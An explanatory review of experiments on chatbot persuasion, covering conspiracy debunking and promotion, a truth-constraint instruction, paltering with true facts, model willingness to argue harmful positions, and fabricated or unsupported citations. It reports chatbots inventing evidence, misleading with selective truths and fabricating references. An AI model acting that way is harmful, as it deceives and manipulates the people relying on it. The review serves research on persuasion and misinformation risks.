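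Citations are hard to separate from facts, even in the ratings. For example, the chatbot told one participant that, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the steel in the Twin Towers had reached temperatures of up to 1,000°C, a claim that includes both a specific figure and an authority. Within conditions, messages with more specific factual claims also tended to score higher for sources and experts (a correlation of 0.41). Part of the apparent benefit of citing an institute may therefore come from the figure that accompanies the citation.

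The topic could also produce the correlation, since the strategy analysis did not adjust for it. Official investigations and scientists have answered conspiracy claims about the Moon landings and September 11 in detail, so a chatbot has plenty to cite. Among people who heard factual arguments, belief in these claims fell by about 21 points for the Moon landings and 18 for September 11, well above average. Belief did not fall among the 17 people who named MKUltra, a secret CIA programme that really existed.

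Because the researchers used ratings of the chatbot's first message, participants who softened their views halfway through and so drew different replies could not have affected the scores. This makes one possible source of error smaller than usual.

After the first experiment, the researchers asked participants whose belief had fallen what they had found persuasive. These participants mentioned facts, evidence and logic far more often than the chatbot's expertise or trustworthiness, a category that also included praise for its use of reliable sources. But the question was about the chatbot's comments, which may have led people to think about content, and people do not always know what changed their minds.

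Some people who did not change their minds complained that there were no references. One wrote, "I wanted their sources." These readers might have been easier to persuade with citations, or they might have found another objection.

Trust in the speaker made a modest difference. In three experiments with 2,594 participants, each additional point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale increased the chatbot's effect by about two points. Even people with low trust lowered their belief by almost 11 points more than the control group. Costello and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the chatbot worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. These results concern trust in the chatbot and may not apply to trust in the institutions and links it cites.

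Praise for the facts doesn't show that they were true. The extraction procedure listed both true and false claims, which the researchers then sorted by type. In the contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were equally strongly associated with people feeling they had learned a lot.

The first experiment gives one indirect sign that the truth helped. A model with web search rated about 70% of the participants' theories as false or mostly false. Among people who held those theories, belief fell by 13.4 points with the baseline chatbot and 2.9 points with the facts removed, compared with 11.0 and 3.8 among all participants. Facts made more difference when the evidence supported the chatbot's argument, though the theories differed in other ways too.

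### Why brevity hurt chatbots in one study and not the other

Chatbots in the contest with debaters lost 4.2 of about 13.9 points when they had to write short messages at human speed, while the concise conspiracy chatbot had no measurable loss. The table compares the two changes, with the figures for unrestricted chatbots in brackets.

| | Concise chatbot, conspiracy beliefs | Restricted chatbots, British policy |
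|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 196 (409) | 55 (294) |
| Messages per conversation | 3 (3) | 6.4 (6.5) |
| Words per conversation | 588 (1,226) | about 350 (about 1,900) |
| Claims per conversation | 17.7 (26.5) | about 12 (about 37) |
| Claims per message | 5.9 (8.8) | about 1.9 (about 5.7) |
| Average added delay per message | none reported | 92 seconds |
| Conversations with shorter messages | 137 | 1,396 |
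| Change in effect (95% interval) | +2.7 points (−1.5 to 6.9) | −4.2 points (−5.5 to −2.8) |

The smaller sample in the conspiracy experiment is not enough to explain the difference in results. The restricted chatbots lost 30% of their effect, which in the conspiracy experiment would have been a loss of about 3.3 points. The interval for the concise chatbot extends only to a loss of 1.5 points, or 2.0 by the preregistered method. The experiment could have missed a loss of one point, but it probably would have detected a loss of three.

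The concise chatbot's messages were short only compared with the baseline. They were still three and a half times as long as the restricted chatbots' messages, and each contained about as many claims as an unrestricted message in the contest. That match is approximate because the researchers used different procedures to count claims. But the concise chatbot made a third fewer claims than the baseline, while the restricted chatbots made two thirds fewer than the unrestricted ones.

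The concise chatbot could also choose what to cut. It used much less rapport (1.12 standard deviations) and slightly less rebuttal (0.35). At 55 words a message, a chatbot has little left to cut except content, which is consistent with participants' lower ratings of the restricted chatbots' arguments.

Diminishing returns could account for much of the difference. In the contest, chatbots gained roughly 1.7 points over the debaters for each doubling in the number of claims. The concise chatbot's drop from 26.5 claims to 17.7 is about 0.6 of a halving, so at that rate it should have lost one point, which is within its interval. The restricted chatbots' drop from 37 claims to 12 is about 1.6 halvings, so they should have lost 2.8 points. That is at the edge of their interval and leaves about 1.4 points unexplained. These estimates are rough because they assume that a point of belief in a conspiracy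 is equivalent to a point of support for a policy.

The delay may explain the rest. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have given participants less opportunity to evaluate the claims and think of counterarguments. If so, waiting a minute and a half before each message would have restored some of that opportunity. Nobody has tested 55-word messages without the delay, so the 4.2-point loss should not yet be attributed to short messages alone.

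The two studies also measured different things. A conspiracy belief is a claim about what happened, and a single fact can remove a reason for holding it. Someone who thinks the Moon landing was faked because the American flag seemed to blow in the wind may drop that argument after learning that a horizontal rod held the flag out. Support for a higher pension age depends on costs, fairness and people's own plans, so an additional claim is more likely to make a message more persuasive. Neither study tested this explanation.

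The effects on conspiracy beliefs and policy opinions may also last for different lengths of time. According to Costello and colleagues, the effect in their earlier conspiracy experiments did not change substantially over two months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months later, the chatbots' effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Because the follow-ups came at such different times, these results don't show that changes in conspiracy beliefs last longer than changes in policy opinions. Neither follow-up compared short messages with long ones.

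## Chatbots arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The chatbots that talked people out of conspiracy theories usually had the evidence on their side, so their success could mean that factual claims persuade even when false, or that only true ones do. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this by having chatbots argue both for and against such theories. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, they found that when chatbots were free to lie, arguing against the theories was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for them. Telling one model to use only accurate claims cut its power to promote a theory by about two thirds, without detectably reducing its power to argue against one.

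### People who were unsure

Costello and colleagues asked each participant to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and to explain why they partly believed it and partly doubted it. They did this because committed believers and sceptics differ in many ways besides their beliefs, so comparing them would not be a fair test of the two sides. A language model screened the answers, and anyone who sounded certain had to try again. The researchers then kept only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). In the first experiment, the average rating was 55.

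The researchers randomly assigned each person to a promoting chatbot, which argued that the theory was true, or a debunking chatbot, which argued that it was false. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and could send up to ten messages. The researchers allowed both chatbots to lie and invent evidence, except in the third experiment.

Some conspiracy theories are true, so the researchers had a model with web search check each participant's theory. The model rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, which means the promoting chatbot was nearly always arguing for something untrue.

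### Similar effects in both directions

The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first used a version with its safeguards removed, the second used the standard version, and the third added an instruction to be accurate.

| Experiment | Participants | Rise in belief with promoting chatbot (95% confidence interval) | Fall in belief with debunking chatbot (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
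| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.6 points (12.2 to 15.1) | 12.1 points (10.1 to 14.1) |
| Standard model | 814 | 11.9 points (10.3 to 13.4) | 12.9 points (10.8 to 15.0) |
| Standard model, told to be accurate | 818 | 4.6 points (2.5 to 6.6) | 11.0 points (8.7 to 13.3) |

In the first two experiments, the difference between the two sides could easily be due to chance. In the first, the truth is unlikely to have had an advantage of more than about one point. The second is less precise and is consistent with an advantage of up to 3.6 points.

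The experiments had no control group, because earlier studies had found almost no change in belief among people who talked to a chatbot about something else. The lack of a control group matters more than usual when comparing two opposite effects, because any general downward drift in belief would make the debunking chatbot look more effective than it was and the promoting one less effective. If belief drifted down by 1.4 points, as it did in the control group of the single-message experiment, the real effects in the first experiment here would be about 15.0 points for promoting and 10.7 for debunking. But that control group started out as believers, and people near the middle of the scale probably drift less.

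One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government spreads chemtrails (chemicals supposedly sprayed from aircraft) to control people's behaviour. The chatbot agreed with the theory and supplied invented evidence, and the participant ended 99% confident. Most participants' confidence changed much less. In the first experiment, conversations promoting a conspiracy theory also raised belief in other conspiracy theories that had not been discussed, while debunking conversations lowered it.

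In these two experiments, participants also gave the promoting chatbot better ratings. With the safeguards removed, they scored it 6.15 out of 10 for giving them information that was new to them, and the debunking chatbot 5.14. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and found it more collaborative. They considered the two about equally biased. Trust in AI rose after both conversations, and slightly more after the promoting one.

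Costello and colleagues suggest that the promoting chatbot seemed friendlier because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so it confirmed their judgement while the debunking chatbot had to challenge it. The preference may not extend to other models, because a pooled analysis in the same paper appears to favour the debunking chatbot.

### False claims on each side

A chatbot made about 35 claims per conversation, although many only gave context or commentary. The researchers focused on the 12 or 13 that directly concerned the theory and could be checked. A Perplexity model with web search scored each from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims that scored below 40 as false. The British studies used a cut-off of 50, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

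| Experiment | False claims, promoting | False claims, debunking | Average accuracy score, promoting | Average accuracy score, debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 11.8% | 65.0 | 77.2 |
| Standard model | 22.8% | 4.5% | 67.5 | 87.0 |
| Standard model, told to be accurate | 5.9% | 4.0% | 85.6 | 89.9 |

In the second experiment, the share of claims that were false was five times as high for the chatbot promoting conspiracy theories as for the one debunking them. If both made the average number of claims, the promoting chatbot made nearly three false claims per conversation, and the debunking chatbot made about one every two conversations. Yet both changed people's beliefs by about the same amount.

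The promoting chatbot's false claims evidently did not make it much less persuasive. It may also have needed them to persuade people as well as the debunking chatbot did, since a debunker can usually find plenty of true evidence against a false theory, while a promoter may soon run out of true evidence for it. Telling both chatbots to be accurate tests this possibility.

### The truth constraint

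Costello and colleagues imposed the truth constraint in the third experiment by telling both chatbots to "always use accurate and truthful arguments", even when arguing for a conspiracy that had never happened. The chatbots were to aim to be both factually accurate and persuasive.

GPT-4o largely followed the instruction. The share of the promoting chatbot's claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, close to the debunking chatbot's share. The promoting chatbot's effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. The debunking chatbot's effect was 11.0 points, slightly below the 12.9 points in the second experiment, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

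The model avoided false claims when told to, so it must have had some idea of which claims were false. Its false claims therefore differed from ordinary mistakes. In the British study of 19 models, nobody had told the chatbots to be accurate, and a similar instruction might have removed many of their false claims too.

Conversations contained an average of 12.0 checkable claims about the theory, compared with 12.6 in the second experiment. These averages combine the two sides, but even if the promoting chatbot accounted for the whole drop, it would have made only about 10% fewer claims. That cannot explain why its effect fell by more than half. So although the total number of claims was the better predictor in the contest with human experts, what a chatbot can claim also matters.

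The comparison between the second and third experiments is weaker than the comparison within each one, because the researchers recruited the samples separately instead of randomly assigning people to a chatbot with or without the constraint. They also changed two things in the chatbots' instructions, removing the explicit permission to lie and adding an explicit ban. No experiment tested GPT-4o with neither instruction, which is the more common situation.

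The constraint also does not stop somebody who wants to mislead, because that person writes the chatbot's instructions and can leave it out. Costello and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. An AI company could try to impose it on all its customers, but the experiment did not test whether a chatbot would still follow it when a customer told it to lie.

### Changing sides or arguing less well

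The constrained chatbot may have been less persuasive because it refused to promote the theory or because it promoted it less effectively. An earlier version of the paper, which covers only the first three experiments and has slightly different estimates, helps distinguish between these explanations.

In about 15% of the promoting conversations, the model did not properly try to argue for the theory. The researchers reviewed 60 of these conversations and found that the model often started on the theory's side, then argued against it while setting out accurate information. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points on average in these conversations (95% confidence interval 7.8 to 21.0).

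The average effect of all the promoting conversations was 4.8 points in this version. If x is the effect where the model complied, then:

0.85 × x + 0.15 × (−14.4) = 4.8

This gives an x of about 8 points. The promoting chatbot lost roughly seven points between the second and third experiments. About half of that loss therefore came from the model arguing against the conspiracy theory instead of for it, and the other half from weaker persuasion when it followed its instructions.

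The paper reports a 67% loss of effect among compliant conversations relative to the second experiment. This fits the other results only if 67% is the share of the effect that remained, since 67% of 11.9 is 8.0.

This division is approximate because the model probably changed sides on the theories that were hardest to defend, and the remaining theories might have been easier to promote anyway. To allow for this, the researchers asked the model to write an opening reply on both sides of each theory, and compared only conversations about theories for which it did both. Debunking was still more persuasive by 3.2 points. The interval runs from 0.2 to 6.1, so arguing for the truth probably had some advantage even when both chatbots argued their assigned sides, though it could have been very small.

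### True claims and false conclusions

A chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories, almost all of them false, increased belief in them while making almost no false claims. Costello and colleagues think it did so by paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which classifies the ways language models disregard the truth, describes paltering as the strategic use of partial truths to mislead or to obscure more important truths.

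American University's *Insights and Impact* describes a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Both events happened, but the vaccine probably did not cause the death. Millions of people saw the story. A newspaper may not intend to mislead anyone with such a headline, but a chatbot instructed to argue against vaccines could use the same fact to mislead people.

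To see why the fact is such weak evidence, suppose that doctors vaccinate ten million people, and that about 1% of people like them die in an ordinary year. Roughly 3,800 would then die within two weeks of the injection even if the vaccine harmed nobody. In general, a fact should change our confidence in a theory according to this rule:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the fact if the theory is true ÷ chance of the fact if the theory is false)

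If ten million people receive a vaccine, at least one of them will almost certainly die soon afterwards, whether or not the vaccine is dangerous. Learning of one such death should therefore barely change the odds that the vaccine is dangerous. A reader who doesn't think of the millions of others who were vaccinated may still find the death alarming.

Checking each claim in the headline would not catch this, because nobody has stated the false conclusion. A conversation can therefore be thoroughly misleading even if 95% of its claims are accurate.

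Speakers can mislead with true facts in ways other than leaving out context. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for distortion by models given true facts, draws on research showing that people's interpretation also depends on which facts a speaker emphasises, the order of the arguments and how precise the numbers are.

The evidence that GPT-4o misled people with true statements is indirect. Costello and colleagues ranked the conversations promoting conspiracy theories in each experiment by the average accuracy of their claims. In the most accurate quarter, belief still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments. The last figure is well above that experiment's overall average, so the constrained chatbots' most accurate conversations were more persuasive than average.

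The choice of theory could explain this pattern, since accuracy differed between topics. If a theory borrows from a real scandal, a chatbot can mention many true details that seem to support it, but if nothing supports the theory, the chatbot has to invent evidence or give up. The truth constraint may therefore protect people less from theories that contain some truth than from baseless ones.

Some people may also have moved toward believing the theory simply because an AI endorsed it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured the effect of an endorsement without any argument. In one experiment, 420 psychology students answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. The researchers then returned to the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Some students saw only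 a message from an "LLM Assistant" that presented the wrong answer as correct, while others talked with a chatbot that argued for it.

The students had been 95% confident on average, but 17% of those who saw the bare message switched to the wrong answer. By the researchers' formula, about 2.5% would have switched at random. After a conversation, 42% switched. The arguments clearly added a lot, but an AI's claim alone had some influence even on people who were nearly certain, and it might have more on people who are unsure.

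### Models that refuse and models that comply

Standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as did the version without safeguards. These figures count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. A separate model read the chatbot's first substantive reply in each conversation and judged whether the chatbot was trying to persuade the participant in the assigned direction. These judgements agreed with human ones 84% of the time.

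The method comes from *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which tested whether leading models will argue for harmful positions. The companies' policies all prohibited harmful persuasion and factual inaccuracy, but many of their models could easily be prompted to violate those policies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, tried to convince a user that chemtrails were real.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that new GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalisation. But Gemini 3 Pro, also a newer model, complied with almost any request in the evaluation.

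In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues compared four of the most capable models available, which kept their ordinary safeguards and were allowed to lie. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, while others made false claims at very high rates. Across the models, the researchers again found no consistent advantage for the truth.

GPT-5.2, which had worked well as a debunker in the single-message experiment, rarely agreed to argue for a conspiracy theory. Its refusals give the truth an advantage even if readers can't tell good arguments from bad. They protect people who use the company's products for their own questions, but the advantage disappears if a propagandist can switch to another capable model that will argue for the theory.

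Whether a chatbot will argue for a conspiracy theory is separate from whether it will invent evidence for it. Under the truth constraint, GPT-4o still took the conspiracy's side in about 85% of conversations but made few false claims. A test that recorded only refusals would have missed most of this improvement, while the remaining paltering (misleading people with true statements) would not show up in a count of false claims.

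### Where the truth may have an advantage

Averages can hide differences in how far individuals move. In the first experiment, 16% of people who talked to the debunking chatbot moved at least 40 points towards its side, compared with 7% for the promoting chatbot, which more often produced small changes. Costello and colleagues interpret this to mean that the promoting chatbot led many people to decide a theory might have some merit, while the debunking chatbot led fewer people to abandon one more completely.

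Part of the difference may come from the scale. Someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40, and the reverse is true for someone who starts at 35. Since participants started at 55 on average, more of them probably had room for a large fall than for a large rise. The researchers looked at the full distribution only after seeing the results, so the finding needs a new test, ideally with people who all start at 50.

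In all three GPT-4o experiments, the more inclined people generally were to believe in conspiracies, the less well debunking worked relative to promoting.

The corrections that followed are better evidence that the harm can be undone. After the chatbot had argued for the conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it might have misled them and checked that they understood. A second chatbot, which could read the whole earlier conversation, then rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below. The participant who had become 99% confident about chemtrails finished at 10%.

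These people still believed the theories more than those who had talked only to the debunking chatbot, whose belief had fallen by 12 or 13 points. The gap was roughly six points in the first experiment and ten in the second. The false claims may have had a lasting effect, but the correcting chatbot was also instructed differently. It was told to address specific errors rather than to be as persuasive as possible.

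The conditions for correction were unusually good, because it came within minutes, addressed exactly what the person had heard, and followed the researchers' admission that they had arranged the deception. After that admission, participants may also have felt foolish reporting that they still had a strong belief. Outside an experiment, a misled person may never hear a correction, or may hear it months later from someone they distrust. The researchers corrected everyone they had misled for ethical reasons, so the experiments cannot show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without correction.

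The debunking and promoting chatbots differed most clearly in how they affected the mock social media posts that participants wrote. The debunking chatbot had a large positive effect on the posts, while the promoting chatbot had little effect. People may be willing to tell a researcher that a theory is more likely than they thought, but reluctant to endorse it publicly. If real posts follow the same pattern, accurate persuasion would spread further than false persuasion. But participants' friends were not going to read these posts, and the people who post most about conspiracies probably differ from the undecided people in this study.

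Choosing undecided people may also have hidden a persuasive advantage of true claims. Jones and colleagues held similar contests on questions with known answers, using a GPT-4.5 chatbot that could lie. In their first two experiments, each student's first conversation was about a question whose answer they felt very sure of. When the chatbot disagreed with them, it persuaded 84% of students if it was right and 57% if it was wrong.

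The difference disappeared on the questions students were least sure about. In the first experiment, the chatbot persuaded them 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a gap that could easily be chance. Students who are confident and correct often know something that conflicts with a false argument, while unsure students have little to check it against. Even among confident students, though, more than half gave up a correct answer. Costello and colleagues had good reasons to study people who were undecided, but those people may be the easiest to persuade with a false argument.

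People could still favour the truth in the long run if they learned which chatbots to believe. Jones and colleagues tested this by giving each student four conversations with a chatbot that was always right or always wrong. In a fifth conversation, the same chatbot argued against the correct answer the student was most confident about. Students who had been shown the correct answer after every conversation accepted the chatbot's false answer 67% of the time if it had been right before and 21% of the time if it had been wrong. They had learned from its record how far to trust it, which also made the reliable chatbot better at misleading them.

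Without that feedback, four conversations full of bad arguments did not make students more careful. They accepted the false answer 48% of the time from the chatbot that had been inaccurate and 38% of the time from the one that had been accurate, a difference that could easily be chance.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared how well chatbots and people with a financial incentive could steer participants towards correct or incorrect answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 both misled participants more effectively than the humans did. When the task was to guide participants to the correct answer, whether a chatbot beat the humans depended on the model. The chatbots' lead over humans was therefore more consistent when they were lying, though this doesn't mean that false answers were easier to defend than true ones. A person may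 hesitate over a lie or struggle to keep the details straight, while a chatbot can write a fluent defence of either answer in seconds.

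## References in chatbot answers: trust, support and invention

The information prompt told persuasive chatbots to cite studies and experts, but the researchers did not score those sources separately from the claims. Experiments on ordinary question answering suggest that people trust an answer slightly more when it has references, and that many don't react when a reference is faulty. Most references from assistants with web search now lead to real pages, but those pages often don't support the claims attached to them.

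### Three ways a reference can fail

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, proposes asking whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose.

Suppose a chatbot writes that a flight tax cut passenger numbers by 8%, and credits the figure to a journal article by a real aviation economist. If she never wrote that article, the reference is a fabricated citation. (The example is invented.)

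A citation can also be unsupported, meaning that it links to a real page that doesn't support the claim. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) gives an example from Google's AI search. An answer about adult vaccines stated that a booster every ten years was recommended for people aged 19 to 26, but the linked article recommended one for a much wider age range.

A source may also support a claim and still be weak evidence for it. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models answering the same medical question, one citing a personal wellness blog and the other a government health agency.

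A claim can be true even if its reference is bad. The flight tax may have cut passenger numbers by 8%, but the reader can't confirm it from an article that doesn't exist.

### Do references raise trust?

Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults nine answers generated by Google's AI search, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and climate change. Some participants saw the answers with clickable references, and others saw the same text without them. All participants rated each answer on seven-point scales for accuracy, believability, completeness, trustworthiness and bias, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one measure of trust.

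References raised trust by 0.09 points, equivalent to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and willingness to share the answer by 0.12 points, equivalent to 2.0. These effects are small, and they are less certain than the main analysis suggests, because it treated nine ratings by one person as if they came from nine people. When the researchers compared the results with those from randomly reshuffled groups, the p-values were 0.03 and 0.04.

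For seven of the answers, the researchers made a second version with one faulty link. The link was broken in five of these versions and led to an irrelevant page in two. Participants in the references group each saw three faulty versions, and they trusted them only 0.02 points less than the correct ones (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.01). The two answers outside these seven already had faulty references when Google generated them, so they could not serve as correct versions.

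Li and Aral conclude that references induce trust even when they are invalid. Their experiment supports this for a single bad link in an otherwise unchanged answer, but it doesn't show that people would trust an answer as much if all its references were fake.

The effect also varied by subject. References significantly raised trust in answers about inflation policy, civilian oversight of the police and jobs lost to AI, but not in answers about gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change, though each of these estimates is noisy. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of answers based on retrieved documents, naming sources raised trust more than the other explanations tested, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored the sources when a question was subjective. References may therefore add little trust when a chatbot argues about fairness.

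In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a version of GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw no references, one or five. Some were shown Google's top results for the answer, while others were shown unrelated references that the software picked at random from those for earlier participants' questions.

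Average trust was 7.7 without references, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance, so in this experiment most of the increase came from having any reference at all. After adjusting for demographics, valid references raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13.

According to the paper's abstract, references raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is weak. The only direct comparison between random references and no references was limited to random-reference answers whose references people had checked. Those answers had an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without references, and the difference was not significant.

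It is also unclear why random references did worse than valid ones. Participants had to move the mouse over a reference to see its web address, and did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with references. The checked answers with random references scored about 0.7 points lower than answers with valid references, which averaged about 8.3. If one answer in ten lost 0.7 points, the overall average would fall by 0.07, but it fell by 0.27. Part of the difference may be chance, especially since this analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent.

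References raised trust by roughly 0.07 standard deviations in Li and Aral's experiment and 0.17 in Ding and colleagues'. O'Keefe's older review found that naming sources increased persuasion by 0.15 standard deviations, but neither experiment measured whether anyone changed their opinion about an issue.

### Votes for irrelevant references

Search Arena is a website where people ask their own questions, read answers from two anonymous models with web search, and vote for the one they prefer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed about 12,000 votes from the spring of 2025. They used a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates how likely one answer is to beat another:

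chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here d is a weighted sum of the differences between the two answers. The number of references had a weight of 0.21 per standard deviation, so an answer with one standard deviation more references than an otherwise equal answer would win about 55% of votes. Length had a weight of 0.33, which corresponds to about 58%.

For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a model to open the cited pages and assess whether they supported the claims. Voters apparently rewarded irrelevant references (a weight of 0.27) almost as much as references that supported their claims (0.29). References that contradicted their claims had no significant association with votes.

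Miroyan and colleagues note that these are correlations. A model that searches more widely may write better answers and also cite more pages, some of them irrelevant. People could then be voting for the better answer and ignoring the references. A vote also records which answer someone preferred, which may not be the one they found more believable.

Among answers with the same number of references, voters slightly favoured those that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media, which are not the most authoritative types of source. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or out of date when the question is about recent news.

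### Few people open the sources

People can't react to a faulty reference they never look at. Li and Aral counted every click on the page, including those on the rating scales. References added about a third of a click and six seconds of reading time per answer, so participants can't have opened many of them. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people checked about 10% of the answers, and even then they saw only the web address.

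People click even less often in everyday searches. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of American adults in March 2025 and reported that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in just 1% of visits to pages that had one (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*). The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* gives the sample as 900 people and nearly 69,000 searches. The 1% is a share of visits, not of users as that headline says, so the share of people who sometimes click could be much larger. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, for example, 42% of those who saw references checked at least one.

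An occasional check could still expose a dishonest chatbot if people then distrusted its other answers. Ding and colleagues looked for this effect but found no noticeable fall in participants' trust in later answers after they had checked a random reference. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest drop.

References can help readers judge claims when the evidence is easy to reach. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested references in answers about data. A floating window showed the steps of the analysis behind each claim. People rated incorrect claims as less accurate with these references than with computer code or no explanation. References in political arguments are usually harder to check, because the reader has to open a long page and find the relevant passage.

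### How often references hold up

Early chatbots worked without web search and often invented references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a study in which Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were completely fabricated. A later audit of medical answers, SourceCheckup, tested whether the cited sources supported the claims. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that the audit found answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the models retrieved documents.

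Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems released by 2025. Some were models with web search, and others were research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not work. Between 3% and 13% probably never had, because the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, held no copy of them, though some may be real pages that the archive missed.

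The two research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight search models. The agents' rate was higher because of Google's agent, which produced most of their links and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than most of the search models.

Three other evaluations from 2026 tested whether cited sources support the claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues gave 130 research questions to 14 models. Seo and colleagues collected 761,495 checkable citations from ten models' answers to questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. *OpenBioRQ* examined references from three models that worked as agents on unsolved biomedical questions.

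| Evaluation | References that lead to a real source | References that support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues, 11 commercial models | 94% to 100% | 39% to 77%, depending on the model |
| Seo and colleagues, ten models | Covers only pages that opened | 55% to 88%, including partial support |
| *OpenBioRQ*, three models | Almost all, except from one model | 37% fully, 47% partly |

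The results vary partly because the evaluations applied different standards. Onweller and colleagues failed a reference if the page contradicted the claim, did not contain it or left it uncertain. They also applied a reference at the end of a passage to every preceding sentence that had none, so they may have failed some references for claims they were never meant to support. Seo and colleagues were more lenient and counted only the two lowest grades on a five-point scale as failures.

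All three evaluations used language models as judges, and results can depend heavily on the judge. In *OpenBioRQ*, one judge marked 15.9% of references as pointing to the wrong paper, and another marked 10.6%. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that showing the judge only the beginning of a source can inflate the rate of unsupported citations severalfold. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters when they tested relevance. If they tested support on the same shortened text, some of the citations marked as unsupported were probably supported by the text that was cut.

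Even by the more lenient standards, between about one in nine and one in three references failed overall. The models are from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

Chatbots also cite weak sources. Seo and colleagues judged 27% of citations to come from a type of source unsuitable for the subject, and the share was nearly twice as high in areas such as medicine, law and finance. Blogs and social media made up 29% of all citations, company websites 21%, and official institutions and research papers together 26%. Source type is a crude measure of quality, since a specialist's blog can be more reliable than a badly maintained official page.

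Models that chose better sources tended to misrepresent them more often. GPT-5 used unsuitable sources for 8% of its citations, but 42% of its citations misrepresented the source. Claude Haiku misrepresented its source in 12% of citations but used unsuitable sources for 30%. This may be because a blog post that answers the exact question is easier to summarise correctly than a long official document. A reader who judged GPT-5's answers by the reputation of the websites they cite would overestimate how well the claims were supported.

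### How a model invents a reference

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. Without a search tool, it cannot look up publications and must rely on the patterns it learned in training. References follow a strict format, so a model can easily continue a sentence about flight taxes with a surname, a year, a title and a journal.

If a paper is famous, its author, title and journal will have appeared together many times in the training text, and the model will usually reproduce them correctly. For an obscure subject, the model may have learned that a certain economist writes about aviation and that a certain journal publishes work on taxes. It can then cite an article that doesn't exist, with a title that would suit both, because each part of the reference is likely given the parts before it.

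The early studies fit this explanation, although they didn't test it. Walters and Wilder often found real authors attached to made-up titles. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* also describes a study of economics references, which found that GPT-3.5 became less reliable as requests became more specialised.

When a chatbot searches the web, the software adds the text and addresses of real pages to the model's input. The model can then copy an address, though it can still invent one. For four of OpenAI's search models, Rao and colleagues found no archived copy of any of the broken links, which suggests that the models had made them up. The researchers also suspect that research agents sometimes combine the addresses of several pages into one, but they could not test this without seeing inside the systems.

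Software can also check whether a link works. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that does this, the share of broken links in their answers fell below 1%. GPT-5.1's share, for example, fell from 16.0% to 0.6%.

Support is harder to check because it depends on what the page and the claim mean. A claim can also lose its support while the model is writing, even if every page is real. Suppose one page reports that passenger numbers fell by 8% after a flight tax, and another reports that rail travel rose. The model combines the two facts in its notes, then puts both in one sentence of the final answer and cites only the first page. The sentence may be true, but the cited page doesn't support the claim about rail travel.

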